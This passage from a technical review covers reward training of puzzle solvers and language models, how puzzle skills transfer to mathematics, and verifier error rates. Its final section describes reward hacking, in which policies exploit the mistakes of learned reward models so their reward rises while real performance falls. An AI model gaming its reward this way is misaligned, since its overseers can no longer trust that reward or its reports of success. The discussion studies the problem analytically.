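Reward training took longer and used more attempts than the first stage, so an improvement over that stage alone would not show that the reward was responsible. Zhang and colleagues therefore included a control. They took the same partly trained network and continued with imitation until it stopped improving, using the puzzles in the full training set that it had not yet solved. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved completely:

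| Sudoku collection | After imitation | After more imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, about 34 clues | 78.19 | 82.82 | 97.79 |
| SATNet, about 36 clues | 70.60 | 71.70 | 92.60 |
| 17 clues | 8.03 | 9.48 | 18.25 |
| Several solutions, 34 or 35 clues | 96.30 | 97.20 | 100.00 |

On the first three collections, training with the reward produced much larger gains than further imitation. The reward for these puzzles came from comparing the network's answers with the solutions, so it added no information about the rules beyond what imitation already provided. The improvement must have come from how the network used the solutions.

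Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions of the network to the fact that a low imitation loss does not guarantee a fully correct grid. That can only be part of the explanation. On the SATNet collection, both versions solved 99.87% of the training puzzles completely, yet on new test puzzles one solved 71.7% and the other 92.6%.

Reward training may have helped because the network practises on its own partly finished grids, including those with mistakes. In the imitation stage, it trains only on correct solutions with noise added. Training the network to imitate its own successful attempts would help test this idea, but the experiment did not include this control. Extra computation is a less likely explanation because the imitation control had stopped improving, although reward training took 2 to 30 hours per task on one H100 graphics processor, compared with 1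 to 7 hours for the first imitation stage.

The gains also carried over, at least in part, to other Sudoku collections. After training on the SATNet puzzles, the imitation control solved 52.9% of the Kaggle puzzles and the reward-trained network solved 85.1%. With the 17-clue puzzles as training data, more imitation lowered accuracy on the SATNet collection from 18.9% to 6.1%, while reward training raised it to 36.6%.

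However, these networks had not learned a general method for solving Sudoku. The network trained by reward on the Kaggle puzzles solved 99.0% of the SATNet puzzles, 23.6% of the puzzles with several solutions, and only 0.02% of the 17-clue puzzles. All four collections have the same rules, so a solver that applied them reliably would not fail so often when the number of clues changed.

Even direct training on 17-clue puzzles left more than four fifths of the test set unsolved. The reward-trained network solved 99.04% of its 17-clue training puzzles, which suggests that it had largely memorised them. If nearly every attempt at a training puzzle succeeds, most advantages are zero, so reward training provides little training signal even though the network would fail on similar puzzles it has not seen. Zhang and colleagues warn that too much imitation makes the network's attempts too similar,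 while too little leaves it without enough successes. They found no general rule for when to switch from imitation to reward training.

Mazes gave the clearest result. Each maze had one solution, and the training set contained 18,000 mazes of each size:

| Maze size | After imitation | After more imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 95.45% | 99.85% | 100% |
| 10×10 | 70.95% | 91.35% | 100% |
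| 15×15 | 51.35% | 58.10% | 100% |
| 20×20 | 43.30% | 58.35% | 100% |

More imitation training nearly closed the gap on small mazes but not on large ones. Reward training also helped with unfamiliar sizes. A network trained on 10×10 mazes solved 12.6% of 20×20 mazes after imitation and 52.5% after reward training. But the task can be solved without a reward. A transformer with 8 million parameters, compared with 5.3 million in Zhang and colleagues' network, had already solved all the test mazes at these four sizes using a different imitation method.

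The improvement was smaller when the network had to find the path with the lowest total weight across a grid of weighted cells. On 12×12 grids, the reward-trained network found such a path in 90.4% of tests, compared with 88.9% after more imitation training. On 30×30 grids, the figures were 80.1% and 71.9%. The reward for this task came from a rule check because several paths can tie for the lowest weight.

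These experiments support using a 0/1 reward after imitation. None of them included a learned reward model, so they cannot show whether one would have worked better or worse. They also do not separate the effect of checking the rules from that of matching answers.

### Obeying the rules and giving the right answer

On 30×30 grids, the reward-trained network produced a connected path in 98.4% of tests but a cheapest one in only 80.1%. The gap was much wider on the sushi task, where the network must predict four of a person's rankings from six others. The table includes earlier methods that used a simpler network:

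| Method | Valid rankings | Matches the person's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 2.72% | 1.01% |
| Semantic loss | 55.28% | 13.59% |
| Loss that also favours a confident choice among valid answers | 96.00% | 18.20% |
| Layer that allows only valid answers | 100.00% | 20.80% |
| Diffusion model after imitation | 99.80% | 21.02% |
| Diffusion model after reward training | 100.00% | 22.54% |

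Zhang and colleagues compared each answer with the person's real ranking, so a valid but incorrect order earned no reward. The policy still gave the wrong answer more than three quarters of the time. These errors can't be blamed on a rule check that accepts any valid ranking, because the reward didn't use one.

The six known rankings do not determine the other four. Two people can agree on those six and disagree about the rest, so logical reasoning could not give the right order in every case. The network can only learn tendencies in people's tastes. There are 151,200 ways to assign six kinds of sushi to places in a ranking of ten, and the training set contained 2,955 people, so most test cases were probably new combinations. With 24 possible orders for the remaining four, random guessing would be right 4.2% of the time, so the network had learned something, but probably little of it from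 the reward. The rise from 21.02% to 22.54% amounts to about 15 more people in a test set of about 985.

A rule check would have been almost useless as a training reward on this task. After imitation training, 99.8% of the network's answers were already valid, so most groups would have contained only valid answers and produced no gradient.

The path-finding task with missing edges shows that a method that obeys the constraints more often can be right less often. A network with a built-in constraint layer always produced a valid path but matched the stored answer in only 37.6% of tests. The reward-trained diffusion model produced a valid path in 80.1% of tests and matched the stored answer in 70.8%. Here the puzzle does determine how short the path must be, so the remaining errors are more clearly failures of the solver. Some mismatches may instead come from the scoring, because a grid can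 have two equally short paths and the comparison accepts only one.

### Small solvers trained by reward in 2026

In *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested a 0/1 reward on GRAM, a recursive network with about 10 million parameters. Like the Tiny Recursive Model, GRAM revises its answer over several rounds, but it adds random variation to its internal state each time, so it can reach different answers to the same puzzle.

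GRAM was first trained by imitation. In a second stage, only the part that controls its random variation was trained, with the rest frozen, and each random change to the internal state counted as an action. A program checked the network's current answer after every round. If the answer was a valid N-Queens board, the program gave a reward of 1 and ended the attempt. An attempt without a valid board stopped after 16 rounds. These checks gave the policy feedback on when it succeeded, which a single reward at the end would not.

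| N-Queens measure | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 8×8, valid answer in one attempt | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 10×10, valid answer in one attempt | 89.7% | 99.1% |
| 10×10, most common answer in 20 attempts is valid | 100% | 100% |
| 10×10, share of all solutions found in 20 attempts | 57.5% | 61.8% |

GRAM could already solve every 10×10 test puzzle by making 20 attempts and choosing the most common answer. Reward training made a single attempt almost as reliable, which saves computation when the network is used. Reward training reduced the range of solutions in the language-model experiments of d'Aliberti and colleagues, but here the range increased slightly. The increase may only reflect the larger number of valid attempts, about 19.8 in 20 instead of 17.9. Freezing most of the network may have helped preserve variety.

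This is a fairly easy setting for a reward to work in. The network already solved nine puzzles in ten, so nearly every group would have contained a success. A 10×10 board also has only 724 complete solutions, as *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) notes, and in that paper's version of the task, 99.5% of the solutions to the test puzzles appeared as training answers. A network can therefore do well by recalling complete boards. Baek and colleagues did not test whether more imitation would have produced the same gain.

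They did not apply the reward to Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard 9×9 puzzles. GRAM, trained by imitation, solved 86.6% of those puzzles in one attempt and 96.1% when it took the most common of 20 answers. The networks that Glass and colleagues list with up to 99.90% accuracy on the collection also learned by imitation. A small network can therefore solve very hard Sudokus without training on a 0/1 reward, although such a reward helped the diffusion model of Zhang and colleagues.

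Training a solver by reward from the start is harder. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which standard algorithms struggled with Sudoku unless programmers specified how to translate the board into logical symbols. In *What must be built in?*, Gao and Huang (2026) made the problem easier by using 4×4 grids and letting the policy fill one cell at a time.

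The policy is a small spiking network, whose neurons send on-or-off pulses, although an ordinary network of similar size gave comparable results. The policy has no access to the solution. A game ends with a reward of +1 when the board is full, or −1 when the policy repeats a digit in a unit or leaves an empty cell with no legal digit.

There are only 288 complete 4×4 grids, so a network could memorise them all. To test for this, Gao and Huang kept 58 grids out of training and built 1,500 test puzzles from them. They also compared the final reward with more detailed signals, including one that rewarded every move that agreed with the solution and another that rewarded only forced moves, which fill a cell where just one digit is legal. Forced moves alone are enough to solve every 4×4 puzzle with a unique solution.

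| Training signal | Solved, new grids | Solved, grids seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at the end of the game | 60.8% | 83.8% |
| Reward for each move that agrees with the solution | 79.2% | 96.0% |
| Reward for each forced move | 89.5% | 95.8% |
| Imitation of forced moves | 100% | 100% |

Random legal moves solve 36.8% of the puzzles on new grids, so the policy learned something useful from the final reward. The same network scored perfectly when trained by imitation, which shows that it could represent the whole method but had difficulty discovering it from rewards.

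Rewarding agreement with the stored solution also rewards lucky guesses, whereas the third signal gives guesses no reward. Suppose a cell could hold a 1 or a 3, and the policy writes 1 without any reason to prefer it. If the stored solution has a 1 there, the guess earns full reward. This encourages the policy to memorize digits from seen grids, which is of little use on new ones. The gap between seen and new grids was 17 points with this reward and 6 points with the third signal.

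Late feedback was a smaller problem than expected. In the hardest puzzles, 61% of wrong first moves lead to a dead end only after further moves. Ending the game immediately after a fatal move gave 63.0% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for the standard reward in matching runs, a difference too small to be conclusive. Earlier moves still shared the penalty, so it was hard for the policy to learn which one was wrong.

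Filling the whole board at once made learning much harder. With a reward based on the finished board, a policy that filled one cell at a time solved 58.5% of puzzles on new grids, while one that filled the entire board in a single decision solved 31.9%. Giving a separate reward for each cell raised the whole-board policy's solve rate to 43.8%.

The imitation network that scored perfectly had copied individual deductions, which are much more informative than a finished grid, so its score does not show that imitation is always better than reward. When Gao and Huang trained a similar network to produce the complete solution in one pass, it solved only 50.9% of puzzles on new grids, fewer than the step-by-step policy trained with the final reward. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose imitation control also learned from finished grids, although the two experiments are not directly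 comparable because a 4×4 puzzle never requires more than forced moves. Gao and Huang also did not tune the learning rate of their reward-trained policies, and the policy trained with the final reward was still improving when training ended.

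## Training experiments with language models

Before reward training begins, a language model has already been trained on text that includes logic, arithmetic and puzzles, so it can usually solve a few easy puzzles from the start. The small policies that Gao and Huang trained had to learn everything from their rewards. Because language models can also do other tasks, researchers can test whether training on puzzles improves their reasoning elsewhere, especially in mathematics.

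### Knights and knaves

In *Logic-RL*, Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles with three to seven islanders. The model earned one reward for correct formatting and another for matching the stored solution. Because each puzzle had exactly one solution, checking answers against the puzzle's constraints would have given the same result for every readable answer.

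| Islanders | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved before training | 49% | 40% | 25% | 11% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Solved after training | 99% | 99% | 94% | 92% | 91% | 80% | 67% |

The training set had no puzzles with eight islanders, and blind guessing would solve only 0.4% of such puzzles, so the model had learned more than the answers to its training puzzles.

Responses grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 during the first 1,000 steps, and words such as "check" and "verify" gradually became more common. The longer reasoning probably did not cause the improvement. When Xie and colleagues compared two runs with different settings, one model improved while its responses got slightly shorter, and the other's responses kept getting longer but the model did not improve.

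The researchers also trained the model to imitate the shortest correct responses sampled from its original version, a control that the diffusion experiments on Sudoku lacked. They measured memorisation by making small changes to training puzzles, as in the earlier study of Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Imitation raised test accuracy only slightly, while memorisation rose quickly. Reward training raised accuracy much more, with little or no extra memorisation. The comparison favours reward training but does not explain its advantage, because reward training differs from imitation both in using fresh attempts from the current policy and in learning from wrong answers.

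Xie and colleagues then tested the model on two American school mathematics competitions, the AIME and the easier AMC. Its score rose by 125% on the AIME and 38% on the AMC, although its training had included no mathematics problems. These are relative gains, and the AIME gain probably started from a low base. In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured a score of 6.3% on the 2024 AIME for a closely related model. A 125% gain from that score would be about 8 percentage points.

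### From one puzzle type to hundreds

*SynLogic* covers 35 kinds of task, including Sudoku, Minesweeper, ciphers and a puzzle related to knights and knaves. Each has its own verifier, and the reward is 1 only if both the format and the answer are correct. Liu and colleagues capped the difficulty at the highest level where either of two strong models of the time could solve a puzzle at least once in ten attempts. They made an easier version for their 7-billion-parameter model, but dropped eight tasks, including Minesweeper, because the model still solved none of the training puzzles in them.

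On new puzzles of the same kinds, accuracy rose from 2.8% to 44.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 1.6% to 52.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model, which was trained and tested on harder puzzles. Both started as base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so some of the gain probably came from learning to give answers in the required form. The instruction-trained versions of the same models scored 9.0% and 12.0% without any puzzle training.

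Comparisons on outside benchmarks are less clear. On Big-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, the smaller puzzle-trained model scored 8.0%, compared with 12.4% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. On the easier Big-Bench Hard (BBH), the puzzle-trained model scored higher, 66.5% to 62.7%. However, He and colleagues found that the scoring missed correct answers that the instruction-trained model phrased in unexpected ways. Their figure for that model was 65.9%, which removes most of the lead, although the puzzle-trained model may have lost points in the same way.

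*RLVE*, the collection of 400 tasks by Zeng and colleagues, does not fix the difficulty in advance. Each task has its own scale of levels. For sorting numbers, a higher level means a longer list. The rule works as follows:

1. Training starts at level 0, the easiest.
2. For each new puzzle, the generator picks a level at random from the task's current range.
3. Once the model has made enough attempts at the top level of the range, the program calculates how many were right. If the share is at least 90%, the top level rises by one. The count then starts again.
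4. The range has a maximum width, so the easiest levels eventually drop out. If the width is four levels, a range of 2 to 5 becomes 3 to 6.

The threshold moves the model on before the training signal fades. With groups of 16 answers, a model that is right 90% of the time gets every answer right in about 18.5% of groups, and those groups provide no training signal. At 99% accuracy, this happens in about 85% of groups.

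Zeng and colleagues compared this adaptive rule with fixed ranges on two tasks, sorting and multiplication. With only levels 0 and 1, the model soon mastered every puzzle and stopped learning. With levels 0 to 100, only a small fraction of the puzzles were of suitable difficulty. The adaptive rule did at least as well as a fixed range of 0 to 20, even though that range matched the test. When they trained models on 256 tasks at once, the top level after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12 across tasks, so no single range would have suited them all. On tasks where the top level stayed at 0, the model never reached 90% accuracy at the easiest level.

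Training on more kinds of task also helped. Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 tasks for testing and trained four different models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Accuracy on the unseen tasks rose with each increase in the number of training tasks. A single task can supply unlimited puzzles, so the variety of tasks must have mattered, not just the amount of data.

Their best-known result concerns ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning for over 20,000 GPU hours and had stopped improving. Training it on the 400 tasks for about 1,100 more GPU hours raised its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU hours raised it by 0.49 points. This is evidence that new problems of suitable difficulty help, but it does not separate the effect of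 the new tasks from that of adaptive difficulty. Both runs used automatic correctness checks, so the result does not show whether one type of reward is better than another.

It is also easy to beat training data that the model has already exhausted. In a fairer test, Zeng and colleagues started from a model with no earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning and trained both versions for the same number of steps. Training on the 400 tasks beat training on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, by about 2 points on average, but the two were roughly equal on the AIME.

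### Rule checks, computed answers and written answers

People wrote all 400 of those tasks. Zeng and colleagues had tried using leading language models to write them, but the results often had ambiguous instructions, unreliable generators or fragile verifiers. *RESYN* still automates the work, but filters the results. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, to write eight tasks for each of about 100 keywords, each task with a puzzle generator and a checking program. After filtering, 418 tasks remained. One filter removed tasks whose higher difficulty levels were not harder for the model.

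He and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 16,000 of the resulting puzzles. They chose an instruction-trained model so that better formatting would not be mistaken for better reasoning. To find out where the benefit came from, they compared three sources of reward. In the first, Claude wrote a program that checks answers. In the second, Claude wrote a program that computes the answer, and Qwen was rewarded for matching it. In the third, Claude worked out the answer in words, and Qwen was again rewarded for matching it.

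| Source of the reward | BBH | BBEH |
|---|---|---|
| Generated checking program | 75.24% | 14.61% |
| Answer computed by generated code | 74.94% | 14.24% |
| Answer written by the model | 68.83% | 14.33% |
| No training | 65.9% | 11.2% |

On BBH, training with the checking program scored 6.4 points higher than training with model-written answers, but only 0.3 points higher than training with code-computed answers, which is within the measurement error. The large difference is therefore between using code and not using it. Claude likely made more mistakes when it solved puzzles in words, so training with its written answers rewarded more wrong solutions and rejected more right ones. He et al. expected this, but it remains an inference because their comparison gives no error rate for the stored answers. A model that makes fewer mistakes in words would probably narrow the gap.

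The experiment is weak evidence that checking rules is better than matching answers, because matching worked about as well once the stored answers came from code. The two methods also overlap in this study, since some of the "checking programs" solve the puzzle and compare results, as in the task of finding the lowest-weight path through a grid. Rule checking should have its clearest advantage on puzzles with several valid solutions, but He and colleagues did not report results for those separately.

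The near tie on BBEH adds little evidence, because all three models scored barely above 13.1%, the score from always giving the most common answer for each task.

He and colleagues also varied the number of tasks while keeping the number of puzzles at about 16,000. The model scored 75.19% on BBH with 400 tasks, 69.85% with 100, and 71.20% with 25. It did best with 400 tasks, but 25 beat 100, so which tasks are sampled also matters.

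### Filtering puzzles that agents write

The training algorithm discards groups of answers that all receive the same reward, so it discards the results of a faulty checking program that rejects everything. A program that accepts some wrong answers does more harm because it stays in use and trains the model to produce those answers.

In *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built SSLogic, a system to catch such faults. It starts from 400 human-written puzzle families. Language-model agents, which can write and run code over many steps, turn these into families with new rules, each with its own generator and validator. After two rounds there were 953 families and 21,389 puzzles. The validators use answer matching, because each puzzle is supposed to have one answer that a solver can compute from the puzzle's underlying data.

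A new family has to pass several tests:

- An automatic check looks for formatting errors, and an agent judges whether the text is clear, complete and suitably difficult.
- Several solvers, written independently, compute the answer to each puzzle. The majority answer becomes the stored one. If there is no majority, the family goes back for revision.
- Five further agents receive only the text of the puzzle, without the underlying data, and solve it by writing their own code. At least three must reach the stored answer.

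The vote among solvers protects against a bug in one of them. If three solvers each erred independently on 10% of puzzles, and their wrong answers always matched, the majority would be wrong on 2.8%. But solvers written from the same data can share a mistake and agree on an answer that does not follow from the text. The blind review is meant to catch this. In a sample of 100 attempted families, the solvers agreed on 93, but only 55 passed the review.

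Of 44 failures that Liu and colleagues classified, 22 were programming bugs, 19 were mostly unsolvable puzzles and 3 were ambiguous descriptions. Each accepted family cost $1.18 on average, and 88% of the budget went on the tests. The rejected families tended to be harder, which is a drawback of the filter. Liu and colleagues did not train models on unfiltered puzzles, so they could not measure how much filtering helped.

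They compared the new families with the original ones by training Qwen3-8B-Base on each set for 240 steps. The model trained on the new set scored higher on SynLogic's puzzles (18.7% against 13.1%) and BBH (75.5% against 72.1%), but slightly lower on Enigmata, a collection of 36 puzzle families by other researchers (13.3% against 13.9%). The new puzzles also led the model to write longer responses, with about 1.2 times as many tokens in total, and roughly half of its advantage remained when both models had used the same number of tokens. With only 236 puzzles in each set, the average gain on logic benchmarks was about 1 point or less. Agents can therefore produce puzzles at least as useful for training as the human-written originals, but the evidence that theirs are better is modest.

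### Learning to call a solver

All these models solve puzzles by reasoning in words. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel instead train a model to translate a puzzle into a formula, which it passes to a symbolic solver. The solver does the search, so the model only has to learn to translate.

Training begins with imitation of 1,260 worked examples that include solver programs. Reward training follows on 1,575 puzzles in which the model must say whether a set of constraints can be satisfied. The reward for the answer is 1 if it is right, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 − ε if it is wrong. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns on average

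$$p-(1-p)(1+\varepsilon),$$

which is positive only when *p* is above (1 + ε)/(2 + ε). With ε = 0.1, that is 52.4%. The penalty thus makes a coin toss unprofitable, but a model with even a slight hunch still does better by answering. For questions with *n* options, the corresponding penalty is −1/(*n* − 1) − ε.

A bad translation can also produce a correct yes or no, since a wrong formula may happen to be satisfiable when the right one is. The model therefore receives another reward of 1 if its formula is logically equivalent to the reference formula. This check is possible because the puzzles were generated from formulas, with a record of which variable stands for which person or object. Most puzzles from other sources have no such record.

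The table gives accuracy on 525 test puzzles. The baseline, ReTool, also lets the model run code, but its reward covers only the format, the answer and whether the code runs.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After SAT-RL | ReTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19.8% | 43.3% | 85.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.1% | 70.0% | 97.2% | 83.5% |

The scores before training are below the 50% that guessing would give because the models often did not put their answers in the required form. Fewer than a fifth of the larger model's responses contained a readable answer.

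Sun and Meel then removed parts of the method one at a time, using the larger model. Without the imitation stage, accuracy fell to 54.9%, about the level of guessing. Without the equivalence reward, it fell to 91.2%, and only 80.6% of the formulas were correct, compared with 94.0% under the full method. About one answer in ten was apparently right without a correct translation. Some responses only loaded the solver and printed a message, which earned a small reward of 0.1 for running code. None of these tests removed only the penalty for wrong answers, so its contribution is unknown.

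The full method also requires the model to use a randomly chosen solver for each puzzle. Without that requirement, the model used one solver, Z3, for over 99% of its calls. Accuracy on the original puzzles barely changed (97.0%), but accuracy on Enigmata fell from 59.9% to 52.7%.

Enigmata was a harder test because most of its puzzles require a full solution rather than a yes or no. The untrained model scored 33.9% and the ReTool model 47.9%. On the logic category, which includes knights and knaves, SAT-RL scored 82.8% and ReTool 83.3%. SAT-RL's overall lead came from other categories, such as code-breaking and sliding-tile puzzles.

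Scores on Enigmata should be treated with some caution. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports fixing verifier defects in 13 of the 36 families. In two families about finding a path that visits every point in a network once, the verifier never accepted "no path" as an answer. Such defects affect every model tested, though not necessarily equally.

### Transfer beyond puzzles

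Several of these studies tested their models on the AIME after training on puzzles alone:

| Training puzzles | Starting model | AIME year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynLogic | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2024 | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| SynLogic | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 2024 | 4.5% | 19.6% |
| RESYN | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2024 | 9.8% | 14.0% |
| SSLogic | Qwen3-8B-Base | 2025 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| SSLogic | Qwen3-8B (Thinking) | 2025 | 63.2% | 65.5% |
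| SAT-RL | Qwen3.5-9B | 2025 | 86.7% | 88.3% |

Every score rose, but the gains were much smaller for models that were already good at mathematics. The last gain is only 4 more correct answers in 240 attempts, but that model had little room to improve, since it solved 28 of the 30 problems at least once both before and after training. Qwen3-8B (Thinking), which had already learned to reason at length, had more room but gained only 2.3 points. Puzzle training may therefore teach a base model habits that a stronger model already has, such as working step by step and checking the result.

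A better test is to add puzzles to ordinary training and see what changes. In *SynLogic*, Liu and colleagues trained one 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, and another on mathematics, code and puzzles, for the same number of steps:

| Benchmark | Without puzzles | With puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH (reasoning) | 18.5% | 28.6% |
| KOR-Bench (logic and rule-following) | 58.6% | 65.0% |
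| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5% | 40.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 34.5% | 35.8% |

The benefit was large on reasoning tasks similar to the puzzles and small elsewhere. Because the number of training steps was fixed, puzzles replaced some of the training on mathematics and code, but performance on those did not decline.

Training on some puzzles does make models worse at mathematics, however. In SSLogic, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on past AIME problems. Adding their own puzzles raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks by 5.4 points. When they also added ARC-AGI, in which the solver must infer from a few examples how to transform a coloured grid, the average fell to 3.7 points below the result of training on AIME problems alone. Responses became shorter too. Liu and colleagues suggest that ARC-AGI rewards quick pattern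 matching over step-by-step deduction. Visual puzzles presented as text may also be a poor match for mathematics.

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier studies of transfer for using fairly easy mathematics tests or including mathematics in the training data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of grid puzzle and tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad problems. They started from an instruction-trained version whose earlier training included mathematics, so any gain would reflect better use of what it had already learned.

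The original model solved 16% of the problems within 32 attempts. Training it to imitate a stronger model's puzzle solutions raised this to 23%. Reward training on puzzles, with partial credit for cells that matched the solution, then raised it to 29%. A version with an added bonus for correct answers with unusual reasoning reached 36%. About a third of the total gain came from imitation. With only 100 problems, the 6-point gain from ordinary reward training is suggestive but not conclusive.

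### New ability or better use of old ability

The 32-attempt measure in that study relates to a wider dispute about whether reward training gives a model new abilities. Such training makes a model solve more problems on the first try, but it may only raise the frequency of solutions the model could already find. The usual test is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains the reasoning. If training raises pass@1 but the original model does as well when both get many attempts, training has only made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. If the trained model solves problems that the original cannot solve with the same large number of attempts, it has gained new ability.

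Early results favoured the first view. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the original models catch up with the trained ones when *k* is large, and sometimes overtake them. Zhou and Li's results on Countdown partly fit this, since their models solved fewer puzzles within 256 attempts as training went on.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with a 0/1 reward, which raised its AIME score from 10.0% to 19.3%. To see what had changed within responses, they let the original model write them but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35%.

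Part of the improvement therefore came from how the model began its answers. This may explain some of the transfer from puzzles to mathematics, because an opening that leads to careful reasoning would help with both. But the other borrowed tokens mattered more, and simple rules such as inserting "Wait" did not reproduce their effect. Zhang and colleagues also found that the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model alone, so training had apparently stopped the model from finding some solutions. The experiment does not settle the dispute, because the original model may have been unable to make those few good decisions itself.

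*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates new abilities because a model that improves at simple steps can then combine them into solutions it could not produce before. It cites experiments on synthetic tasks, including Countdown, in which pass@*k* rose substantially. For example, suppose a puzzle needs 20 deductions in a row and the model gets each one right half the time. It then solves the puzzle about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per deduction to 90%, the model solves the puzzle in 12% of attempts, which in practice is a new ability.

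The answer thus depends partly on how many attempts a model gets before it is judged unable to solve a problem. With 32 attempts, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of failing on every one. Some of the problems that Maniparambil and colleagues count as newly solvable may be ones the model could already solve at a similarly low rate. Large values of *k* can instead overstate a model's ability when there are few possible answers. On a knights-and-knaves puzzle with eight islanders, 256 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right answer, so a high pass@256 would not show that the model could reason. Sudoku is a better test because guessing has practically no chance of success.

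Whether training gives a model new abilities probably also depends on the problems it trains on. Zeng and colleagues raise the difficulty gradually, so the model keeps getting problems that it couldn't solve at the start but can now solve some of the time. This makes it more plausible that the model gains new abilities than if it trained on a fixed set of problems.

### Released models

Developers have also used such rewards outside puzzle research. DeepSeek used them for the logic tasks in DeepSeek-R1's training, and ProRL-1.5B-v2 was trained by reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, logical reasoning, science and instruction following, according to Zeng and colleagues. Logic was only one part of the mixture for both models, so their abilities cannot be attributed to the logic training. ProRL-1.5B-v2 had already been trained on logic problems before Zeng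 and colleagues added their 400 tasks, so their 3.37-point gain came on top of that training.

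## Measured errors of rule-based checks and learned judges, and their effect on training

DeepSeek and other developers chose rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks largely because policies had exploited learned reward models. Later measurements show that rule-based verifiers also make errors, and that the type of error often matters more than the error rate.

### Why developers moved away from learned reward models

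Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy trains for a long time against a learned reward model. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judge. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then trained a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

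The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, because the policy had begun to exploit the small model's mistakes. The same thing happened without any training, when the researchers sampled *n* responses and kept the one that the small model scored highest. In that case the large model's score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where *d* measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the policy's usual ones (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, log *d* replaces *d* inside the bracket.

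Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Penalizing the policy for drifting from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs in methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

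*DeepSeek-R1* reports that, in a large training run, the policy's reward from a helpfulness reward model rose while its performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declined. This is limited evidence against learned verifiers, because the reward model was trained only on prompts that needed no reasoning and so was never taught to recognise a correct program. A model trained to judge correctness might do better.

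### How errors weaken the signal

Let *p* be the false-positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts, and *q* the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. A wrong answer then earns *p* on average and a right answer earns 1 − *q*. The difference between them is

$$J=(1-q)-p=1-p-q.$$

A perfect verifier has *J* = 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has *J* = 0. If *J* is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, as a program with a reversed condition would.

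Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this model of errors in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Gupta and Joshi report their measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so *J* = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896. A language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so *J* = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502. The judge's average signal is about half as strong as a perfect verifier's.

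Group-relative advantages complicate this, because they also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a share *s* of the policy's answers is right, the mean reward is *m* = *p* + *Js*. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{m(1-m)}}.$$

The table applies this formula to the two verifiers and to answer matching on a puzzle with two solutions, where the policy finds both equally often and the stored solution is chosen at random.

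| Verifier | *J* | Gap when half the answers are right | Gap when a tenth are right | Accepted answers that are wrong when a tenth are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 0% |
| Rule-based checker | 0.896 | 1.80 | 3.14 | 0% |
| Language-model judge | 0.502 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 78% |
| Answer matching, two solutions | 0.5 | 1.15 | 2.29 | 0% |

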